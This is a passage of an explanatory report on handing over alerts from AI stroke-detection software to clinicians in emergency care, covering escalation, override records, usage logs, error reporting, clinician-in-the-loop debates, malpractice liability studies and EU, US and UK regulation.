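|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The alert goes to the person on duty in a set role | Tested as part of a heart-attack alert |
| Acknowledgement | That person accepts the task | Argument |
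| Time limit and escalation | If nobody accepts in time, the alert goes to someone else | Argument |
| Independent look | A clinician examines the scan itself | Tests of reading with and without software |
| Recorded decision | The clinician records the decision and the reason for any override | Observed with other kinds of alert |
| Fallback | Staff switch to an agreed method when the software fails | Argument |
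| Error report | The clinician tells the people who monitor the software | Survey evidence and argument |

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies. In one, a program detected heart attacks and alerted physicians on their smartphones. The time from the patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes.

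The time from the heart tracing to the call for the catheter team fell by only 2 minutes, from 6 to 4. Much of the 8-minute gain therefore probably came from elsewhere in the process. The result also combines the effects of detection and notification, so it can't show how much the choice of recipient contributed.

Choosing the right recipient can be difficult. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. A stroke alert should follow the duty rota, so that it reaches whoever is on call rather than a recipient fixed at installation. Task-sharing apps for clinicians already offer some of the necessary functions. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes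 one called Hark, which lets clinicians assign tasks for a patient, sends notifications and keeps a record of who did what.

The time limit sets how long an alert can go unanswered before it passes to the next person. Suppose the limit is 5 minutes and each recipient has a 90% chance of accepting the alert in that time. Then 10% of alerts are still waiting after 5 minutes, 1% after 10 minutes, and 0.1% after 15 minutes.

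This calculation assumes that recipients fail to respond for unrelated reasons. If the hospital's wireless network is down, nobody's phone receives the alert, and adding more names doesn't help. The last stage of escalation should therefore use a different route, such as a call from the switchboard to a landline. A shorter time limit can also alert a second person unnecessarily. If only 70% of recipients accept within 2 minutes, a 2-minute limit would send 30% of alerts to a second person, who would often find that the first was already dealing with them.

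For the independent look, a clinician opens the original images, not just the software's marked picture, and preferably forms an impression before seeing the marks. This is the only step in the table that can show whether the software was right. For patients whose symptoms already suggest a severe stroke, it should happen whether or not the software sends an alert.

The fallback needs a trigger, because a failed analysis sends no alert. No scan in the Viz LVO test described earlier took more than 8 minutes to process, so a hospital using a similar product could set a timer to warn staff if no result has arrived after 10 minutes. Staff then need to know whom to phone, because the software will not have prioritised the scan.

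A hospital can also test the whole chain by sending a stored scan with a known blockage through the software and checking that the alert reaches the right phone. With one test a day, a fault that begins at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Hourly tests reduce that average to 30 minutes but interrupt the recipient 24 times a day. To limit interruptions, the hospital could run the hourly tests only as far as its message server and send one test a day all the way to the phone.

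Testing the parts separately doesn't show that the complete procedure works, because staff may ignore a well-designed alert if the first few steps take too long. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* found 53 studies of handover technology up to January 2024, of which 33 were pilots. None of the 53 reported successful clinical use of AI to improve handover. The review covered only handover between clinicians, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tested a complete handover from software to clinicians. A test could introduce the procedure at hospitals in random order and measure the time to a correct decision, including for patients without an alert.

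### One patient at night, with three software errors

At 2 a.m., staff at a small hospital finish a CT angiogram of a patient with severe weakness on one side. The patient's plain CT scan shows no bleeding. The hospital can't remove clots, and the nearest stroke centre is 45 minutes away by ambulance. A radiologist is on call at home.

The hospital's software covers the carotid artery and both the trunk (M1) and first branches (M2) of the middle cerebral artery. It may miss a blocked M2 branch, flag an open one as blocked, or return no result. The times below are assumptions chosen to show how the steps work:

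- The software normally returns a result in 5 minutes, which was the average in the test of Viz LVO.
- If someone phones the radiologist, the reading is complete 10 minutes later.
- If nobody phones, the radiologist reports the scan at 02:45.
- An ambulance takes 20 minutes to arrive.

The table compares three ways of working by the time at which the emergency doctor learns the true state of the artery.

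| Software error | Act on alerts, otherwise wait for the report | Have alerts read at once and chase missing results | Also phone the radiologist as soon as the scan ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed M2 blockage | 02:45 | 02:45 | 02:10 |
| False M2 alert | 02:45, with the patient already in an ambulance | 02:15 | 02:10 |
| No result | 02:45 | 02:20 | 02:10 |

In the case of the missed blockage, the software raises no alert, so acknowledgement, time limits and escalation don't help. Listing the arteries not assessed doesn't help either, because the software did assess M2 and got it wrong. Only the phone call at the end of the scan, prompted by the patient's symptoms, catches the error.

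The call brings the diagnosis forward by 35 minutes. If the earlier estimate of the harm from delay holds, a patient with a 50% chance of a good outcome if diagnosed at 02:10 would have about a 44% chance if diagnosed at 02:45. This applies only if removing the clot would help, which is uncertain for many M2 blockages, so the stroke centre still has to decide whether to accept the patient. The call takes 10 minutes of the radiologist's time, and other patients' scans wait that much longer. If the radiologist doesn't answer within 5 minutes and the doctor phones a second reader, the diagnosis comes at 02:15.

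**The false alert.** Under the first way of working, the doctor orders an ambulance at 02:05 and the patient leaves at 02:25. The radiologist reports an open artery 20 minutes into the journey. Even if the crew turns back immediately, they return at 03:05, so the ambulance has been unavailable for an hour. The stroke centre may also have called in its catheter team.

If the radiologist reads the scan as soon as the alert arrives, the doctor knows by 02:15 that the artery is open. The doctor can still order the ambulance at 02:05 and cancel it 10 minutes later, before it reaches the hospital. When an alert is correct, the reading does not delay the patient, because it is complete before the ambulance arrives.

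Waiting for the reading before ordering the ambulance would delay every patient with a correct alert by 10 minutes. If 77 of 100 alerts are correct, as with two of the products described earlier, and each of those patients has a 50% chance of a good outcome, the delay lowers that chance to about 48%. Per 100 alerts, waiting would therefore lead to about 1.5 fewer good outcomes and 23 fewer ambulance calls. Ordering the ambulance and starting the reading at the same time avoids nearly all of this loss of good outcomes.

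The software gave **no result** for about 6% of the scans in the Viz LVO test. When this happens, the emergency doctor may think the software has found nothing unless a timer gives a warning. In this case the timer alerts the doctor at 02:10, and the doctor phones the radiologist and has the reading by 02:20. The timer does not harm the patient, although a slow analysis will sometimes trigger a needless warning.

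A doctor who phones the radiologist at the end of the scan gets the answer at 02:10 with or without the software. For a patient with such obvious symptoms, the software then adds little beyond a second check. Its alerts could matter more for patients with milder or confusing symptoms, whose scans nobody would otherwise read urgently.

### Recording overrides

After the false alert, the emergency doctor cancels the ambulance and records an override, a decision against the software's output. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* stresses that an override does not by itself indicate unsafe care or alarm fatigue. The alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have known of an exception. The review recommends monitoring response times, reasons for overrides and later safety problems alongside the override rate.

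Doctors' reasons for overriding an alert can be revealing. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that advised doctors on treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and had to select a reason from a list.

| Reason for the override | Number |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
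| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

In 88% of the overrides, clinicians gave one of the first three reasons, which meant they were postponing the decision without rejecting the advice. A hospital that counted all 742 overrides as disagreement would conclude that the alert was usually wrong. In some free-text comments, clinicians also left the decision to another physician. If that physician never received the task, the handover failed, even though the record contained a reason.

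For a stroke alert, the list of reasons should separate software errors, such as "artery open" and "artery narrowed but not blocked", from correct alerts that need no transfer, such as "old blockage" and "patient not suitable for clot removal". Counting these correct alerts as false alarms would make the software look worse than it is. A reason that postpones the decision, such as "awaiting further imaging", should require a name and a time.

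Clinicians will avoid a slow form. In one emergency department that Saleem and colleagues describe, alerts about possibly inappropriate scans took an average of 24 seconds to deal with, and doctors changed 0.1% of all imaging orders in response. That percentage understates how often doctors followed the alerts they saw, because it includes orders that triggered no alert, but the benefit was still small for the interruption.

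If doctors must give a reason only when they override the software, accepting its answer is easier, which could encourage automation bias. A fairer form would require one tap either way, with an option such as "blockage confirmed on images" for doctors who agree. In an emergency, staff should be able to act first and complete the record afterwards.

An emergency exception can become routine, as with hospital medicine cabinets. Nurses can override the cabinet to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that staff also do this when there is no emergency, and that queues and unclear rules may contribute. The equivalent in stroke care would be regularly ordering transfers on an alert alone because the radiologist is slow to answer. A hospital can look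 for this by comparing when each transfer was requested with when someone first opened the images.

### A log of every use

An override record covers only the cases in which a clinician responded. To study missed blockages and failed analyses, investigators need a record of every scan the software received. Noori and colleagues propose a standard for such records, called MedLog. Each time someone or something runs a model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields:

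1. a header with the time and an identifying number
2. the model and its version
3. the person or program that ran it
4. the patient or other subject
5. the input data, or a reference to them
6. internal details, such as uncertainty estimates
7. the output that people saw
8. what happened afterwards
9. feedback from users

The system starts the record when the analysis begins and adds to it later, so even a failed analysis is recorded. A hospital could therefore count how often its stroke software returned no result. The record has no dedicated fields for the named recipient, the time of acknowledgement or the arteries not assessed. Hospitals could store these in existing fields, but they would need to agree on how, or their records would be hard to compare.

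Noori and colleagues piloted MedLog in four places. The smallest pilot, in Ho Chi Minh City, produced 3,406 records from 15 patients, and the largest, in New York, produced 2.9 million in 244 days, or about 12,000 a day. The pilots show that hospitals can collect these records at very different scales, but they did not measure whether logging makes patients safer.

Staff in Bern had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about the same alarm rate in that hour as those who remained stable, so the early alarms did little to identify who was at risk. The hospital therefore stopped sending these alarms to physicians. Some may still have been useful, but doctors are usually at the bedside then.

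Records of what happened next are the hardest to complete. A patient with a missed blockage may have the clot removed at another hospital that keeps separate records. Noori and colleagues also note that linking an output to the clinician who used it can be difficult when several people on a ward share a patient's care. Naming a recipient for each output would make this easier.

### Reporting errors

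A log records the software's outputs, but it may not show which ones were wrong. The doctor who cancelled the ambulance and the radiologist who found the missed blockage should therefore each report the error to the people who monitor the software. Their reports should include the record number from the log, what they saw and did, and whether the patient came to harm. Clinicians should also report near misses, because although the patient with the false alert came to no harm, the next one might be halfway to the stroke centre before anyone looks at the images.

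Reports can also go outside the hospital. In 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care. It investigates reports from hospitals and clinicians across the United States and shares its findings with those who submitted the reports. If ten hospitals each reported the same rare error once, ECRI's investigators could notice a pattern that no single hospital could recognise.

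AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, nearly a third had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. Eleven people (about 9%) reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected care. The survey counted people rather than uses of the software, and they may never have learned of many errors, so these figures are not error rates.

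Voluntary reports have the same weakness. Clinicians notice a false alert immediately but may never learn that the software missed a blockage, so a hospital that relied on reports would mostly hear about false alerts. Fear of blame can also stop staff from reporting problems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*, ECRI advises hospitals to encourage staff to speak up about problems with AI and to investigate their concerns. The failure to recognise and report harm is fifth on ECRI's list of patient safety concerns for 2026.

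Staff are more likely to keep reporting if they see that something changes as a result. Kim (2026), in *When teamwork is not enough*, analysed 394 sets of survey results from hospital units. A one-point higher teamwork score went with a handover score 0.46 points higher in units that reviewed problems and checked whether their solutions worked, and 0.37 points higher in units that did less of this. All the scores came from staff opinions collected at one time, so the study can't show that learning from errors improves handovers. The people who monitor the software should still tell the doctor who reported the false alert what they found, and warn colleagues if the same narrowed artery is likely to trigger it again.

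## Who is responsible after the handover

A handover gives a named clinician the next task, such as reading a flagged angiogram by 02:15, but it doesn't determine who is responsible if the patient is harmed. A professional regulator may ask the clinician to justify the decision, and a court may order the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer to pay compensation. Policies often treat the clinician's review as the main protection against software errors, so the clinician can get most of the blame when an error gets through.

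### Does a clinician in the loop make the software safe?

A clinician is in the loop if they have to review software's output before it affects care. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) argues for a strict version, in which a licensed physician reviews every output and keeps final authority over it. Medical Protection (2025), a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, explains that human reviewers bring professional judgment and context to the decision.

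The argument that this makes the system safe has four premises:

1. The clinician sees the output before it affects the patient.
2. The clinician can recognise when it is wrong.
3. The clinician has the time and authority to override it.
4. The clinician does override it.

The clinician stops an error only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded, the clinician stops 66% of errors (0.9⁴) and about a third still reach patients. The clinician would then make the system safer than the software alone, but a hospital couldn't rely on the review to catch every error.

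Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* that this model relies on a fragile assumption, namely that clinicians can reliably detect and correct the errors of complex software while also caring for patients. In their view, this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

If triage software misses a bleed, the scan waits behind the flagged ones, and no physician has approved the delay. The World Medical Association's rule, taken literally, would forbid this because the output affects care before a physician reviews it. According to Michigan Law, the law professor Nicholson Price argues more generally that clinicians are often unavailable to oversee AI, ineffective at it, or both.

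If a radiologist still reads every scan, the software's error isn't final. That is more reassuring in an emergency department, where someone opens each scan within minutes, than for outpatients, whose unflagged scans waited more than five hours in one of the studies described earlier.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor knows that they disagree but doesn't know which of them is wrong. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises Price's related point that many clinicians know little about how AI works or how it can be systematically biased.

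Clinicians may not need to understand the software to judge the patient. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) point out in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* that clinicians can talk to patients and see how ill they look, which the software may not be able to do. This argument works well when the evidence is visible, as when a mark on a scan covers a calcium deposit, but less well for a forecast, which nobody can check at the time.

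Clinicians can't reliably detect drift from individual results. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, each extra miss looks like any other negative result. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that clinicians who can't inspect the training data, control updates or detect drift on their own shouldn't bear full responsibility.

Price warns that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded hospitals. Habli and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Clinicians can either check every output in full, which repeats much of the work the software was meant to save, or give up some control and trust the software. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* defends clinician review as the best way to protect patients, but it accepts part of this point, acknowledging that the mental work "does not vanish; it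 shifts".

The best reply is that hospitals can provide the missing conditions for effective oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes matching the amount of oversight to the possible harm, which would save clinicians' time for diagnosis, triage and treatment. Either approach costs money, because a hospital that bought software to save staff time would have to spend some of that time on oversight.

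Automation bias leads some clinicians to accept wrong outputs they could have caught. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet article that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn oversight into cursory approval.

In a JAMA article from August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, having humans correct it is likely to make results worse. According to Physicians Practice (2026), they expect such AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

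Their argument depends on how often clinicians override correct outputs. Suppose clinicians correct 66% of wrong outputs and wrongly reject 2% of correct ones. If the software errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, review leaves 34 errors and adds 18, reducing the total to 52. If the software errs in 10 cases, review leaves about three errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 23. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes when the software's error rate is below about 3%.

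Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that patients with chest pain wouldn't want a language model to treat them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. These preferences matter, but they don't show that oversight improves results. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji replies that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution.

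Whether AI outperforms clinicians also depends on the task. Trainee radiologists did better than the bleed-detection products in the Danish and Geneva studies, so the JAMA argument wouldn't apply there. The argument has more support for written advice, where leading language models scored higher than physicians who could consult such a model. But those scores come from written test cases, so they don't show that a model can safely treat patients alone.

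### How blame can reach the person with the least control

Clinicians are the last people to handle a software error before it affects the patient, and their names are in the record, but they may have had little chance to prevent it.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| After a scanner update, the software misses faint bleeds | The hospital and the manufacturer, by testing | No alert, as for a healthy patient |
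| The alert threshold is too high | Usually the manufacturer | No alert |
| The alert goes to a doctor who is off duty | The hospital | Nothing |
| The software marks a calcium deposit, and the radiologist reports a bleed | The radiologist | The mark and the image beneath it |

The clinician clearly has the best chance of catching the mistake only in the last case. Habli and colleagues warn that developers often add a clinician at the end of the process, who may then bear the moral responsibility and legal liability. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, most participants thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patient outcomes. But they disagreed about the developers' share, and one doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers.

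*Navigating the new frontier* (de Andrade, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in stroke care, explains that a court could find a physician negligent for following AI advice that a reasonable physician would have questioned. It could also find a physician liable for overriding advice that turned out to be correct. The test is the standard of care, meaning what a competent physician would have done in similar circumstances, but courts have little precedent for applying it to AI.

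In American law, the "learned intermediary" doctrine can also protect manufacturers. It treats the physician as the person best placed to weigh a product's risks for a particular patient, so a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. This makes sense for a drug with known side effects, but less so for software if the physician can't find out how it reached a result or whether its accuracy has changed.

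### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who were being sued. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and another had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the bleed:

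| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Far more participants blamed the radiologist when the AI found the bleed. Agreement with the AI may have reduced blame slightly, but the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance with groups of at most about 270 people.

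The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong (1.7% in the invented hospital). Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. A hospital's monitoring records could therefore also matter in court if they include enough confirmed cases to give a reliable error rate.

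AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on a test of whether the order of work matters. It describes the case of a 50-year-old with a possible stroke. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The treating physician gave a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleed and caused irreversible brain damage.

Of 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of 140 others who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

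The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants were responding to how the radiologist had worked. An independent first reading may also reduce automation bias, as discussed earlier, so it could make patients safer as well as protect the radiologist legally. However, the second reading takes time, and the study didn't test cases where the AI also misses the bleed.

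Neither experiment can predict the outcome of a real trial, because participants judged invented cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end in a settlement, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

The results still suggest why clinicians might be reluctant to override software. Most alerts in the Danish emergency department were false, so a radiologist who dismissed one would usually have been right. But a court would hear only about the dismissals that harmed someone. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues that this encourages radiologists to agree with AI, and that patients then suffer anxiety and discomfort from extra tests.

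An experiment with 2,000 American adults looked at physicians who accepted or rejected AI treatment advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, physicians who follow AI advice to give nonstandard treatment may face less legal risk than many expect. If accepting the software's advice is legally safer than rejecting it, the threat of a lawsuit weakens the oversight clinicians are supposed to provide.

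De Andrade and colleagues expect physicians to protect themselves in a different way, by keeping to their usual practice and using AI only to confirm what they already think. Patients would then not benefit from alerts that could have corrected a missed diagnosis.

### Dividing responsibility between manufacturer, hospital and clinician

The main alternative is to give each party responsibility for what it controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, recommends agreeing on this division before anyone uses the software:

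- Developers answer for design, testing, documentation, security and updates.
- Hospitals answer for choosing the product, testing it locally, monitoring it, training staff and designing the work around it.
- Clinicians answer for using it within its intended purpose and applying professional judgment.

In the previous section's example, the software missed a patient's blocked M2 branch. The emergency doctor waited until 02:45 for the radiologist's report, although the severe symptoms were reason enough to phone at once. The doctor may bear some responsibility for waiting. The hospital may bear some if it had no rule about phoning the radiologist when there is no alert, and the manufacturer may bear some if it concealed in its instructions how often the software misses M2 blockages.

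Under shared liability, a court could divide the compensation according to each party's part in the harm. This is fairer to the doctor, but the patient may have to prove a case against the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer, and the last two hold most of the technical evidence. It would be simpler for the patient if the hospital paid in full and then recovered the manufacturer's share. Either arrangement requires records of the software version, the output and the time to show where the error began.

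The World Medical Association wants liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role, but it also says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. These positions are compatible only if "final responsibility" means a professional duty to justify the decision, not liability for every error that contributed to it.

Habli and colleagues also suggest dividing the work differently, through what they call decision referral. The software makes the decisions it can make with high certainty, and clinicians make the rest without having to recheck the software's share. Clinicians then don't have to vouch for outputs they had no time to examine, so responsibility for those outputs has to rest with the manufacturer and the hospital. The arrangement has the weaknesses of any deferral rule, including errors the software makes with high certainty. It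 may also reduce clinicians' work by less than it reduces their number of cases, because the software takes the easy ones.

Until the law is clearer, de Andrade and colleagues advise clinicians to record why they followed or rejected the software. In their sample note, the software finds no reason to remove a clot, but the patient has severe symptoms that suggest a hidden blockage. The neurologist orders a catheter angiogram and explains that movement during the scan may have affected the software's result.

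The note also states that the developers trained the software mainly on high-quality images. Few neurologists could know this about a commercial product, so a safer note would record only the patient's symptoms and the visible blur on the scan.

### What the law requires

Laws on medical software mostly bind manufacturers, and sometimes hospitals. A clinician's liability usually depends on general negligence law, which varies by country and, in the US, by state. The table separates binding rules on oversight from non-binding guidance.

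| Source | Status | Manufacturer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but postponed | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | – | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding, but postponed | – | Assign oversight to trained people with authority and support | Carry out the oversight role the hospital assigns |
| US definition of a medical device | Binding | Submit the software to FDA regulation unless it meets all four exclusion criteria | – | – |
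| FDA guidance on decision support | Not binding | Explain the basis of a recommendation so that a clinician can review it | – | – |
| FDA letter on stroke software | Advice | – | Know which arteries the product covers | Don't use triage software for diagnosis |
| UK medical device law | Binding | Meet safety and performance requirements | – | – |
| NHS guidance, as of 2024 | Guidance | – | Leave the final decision to a human | Make the final decision |

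Much medical AI counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires such a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output or stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital using the system has to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

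These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Until then, hospitals and manufacturers have to rely mainly on the EU's medical device regulation. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out that this regulation requires safe devices but has no specific rule on human oversight. The article applies the AI Act to software that rules out prostate cancer on some MRI scans without a radiologist. The software sends uncertain scans for manual review, but the article argues that users must also be able to send any other scan to a radiologist, for example because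 the image is poor. The Act therefore doesn't require a clinician to approve every output in advance, whereas the World Medical Association does.

Advice on compliance can go beyond the law. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and structured procedures for overrides as good practice, but a hospital could meet its legal duty in other ways.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence, but generally still has to show the defect and the harm it caused.

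**United States.** Whether the FDA regulates the software depends partly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, as the first section explained. This test applies to the product and doesn't require clinicians to carry out the review or hospitals to allow time for it.

The FDA revised its guidance on this test in 2026. In it, the agency asks developers to describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic and supporting evidence in terms that the clinician can understand. The agency considers software for time-critical decisions a poor fit for the exclusion, because the clinician may have no time to weigh the reasons for its advice. A tool that advises on clot-dissolving drugs during a stroke could therefore need FDA authorisation even if it only reads text.

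The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and is not legally binding. A developer can argue that its product meets the law in another way, but it risks enforcement if the FDA disagrees. The FDA regulates the product, not the practice of medicine, so a patient who sues a clinician or hospital for negligence usually relies on state law.

**United Kingdom.** The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Habli and colleagues explain that the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, oversees the software, while the Care Quality Commission and other health regulators oversee its use. They warn that approval as a device doesn't make the software safe in a particular hospital. The software inventory that hospitals must keep by law, described earlier, doesn't ensure that anyone checks the outputs.

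According to Habli and colleagues in 2024, NHS guidance requires a human to make the final decision when AI is used. This doesn't help when a clinician has no time to check the AI's output. The Royal College of Radiologists' advice on monitoring, described earlier, partly addresses this problem by giving each department its own duties.

An NHS hospital normally pays compensation for the negligence of the staff it employs. This protects its doctors from most of the cost of a claim, but they may still have to justify their decisions to the professional regulator.
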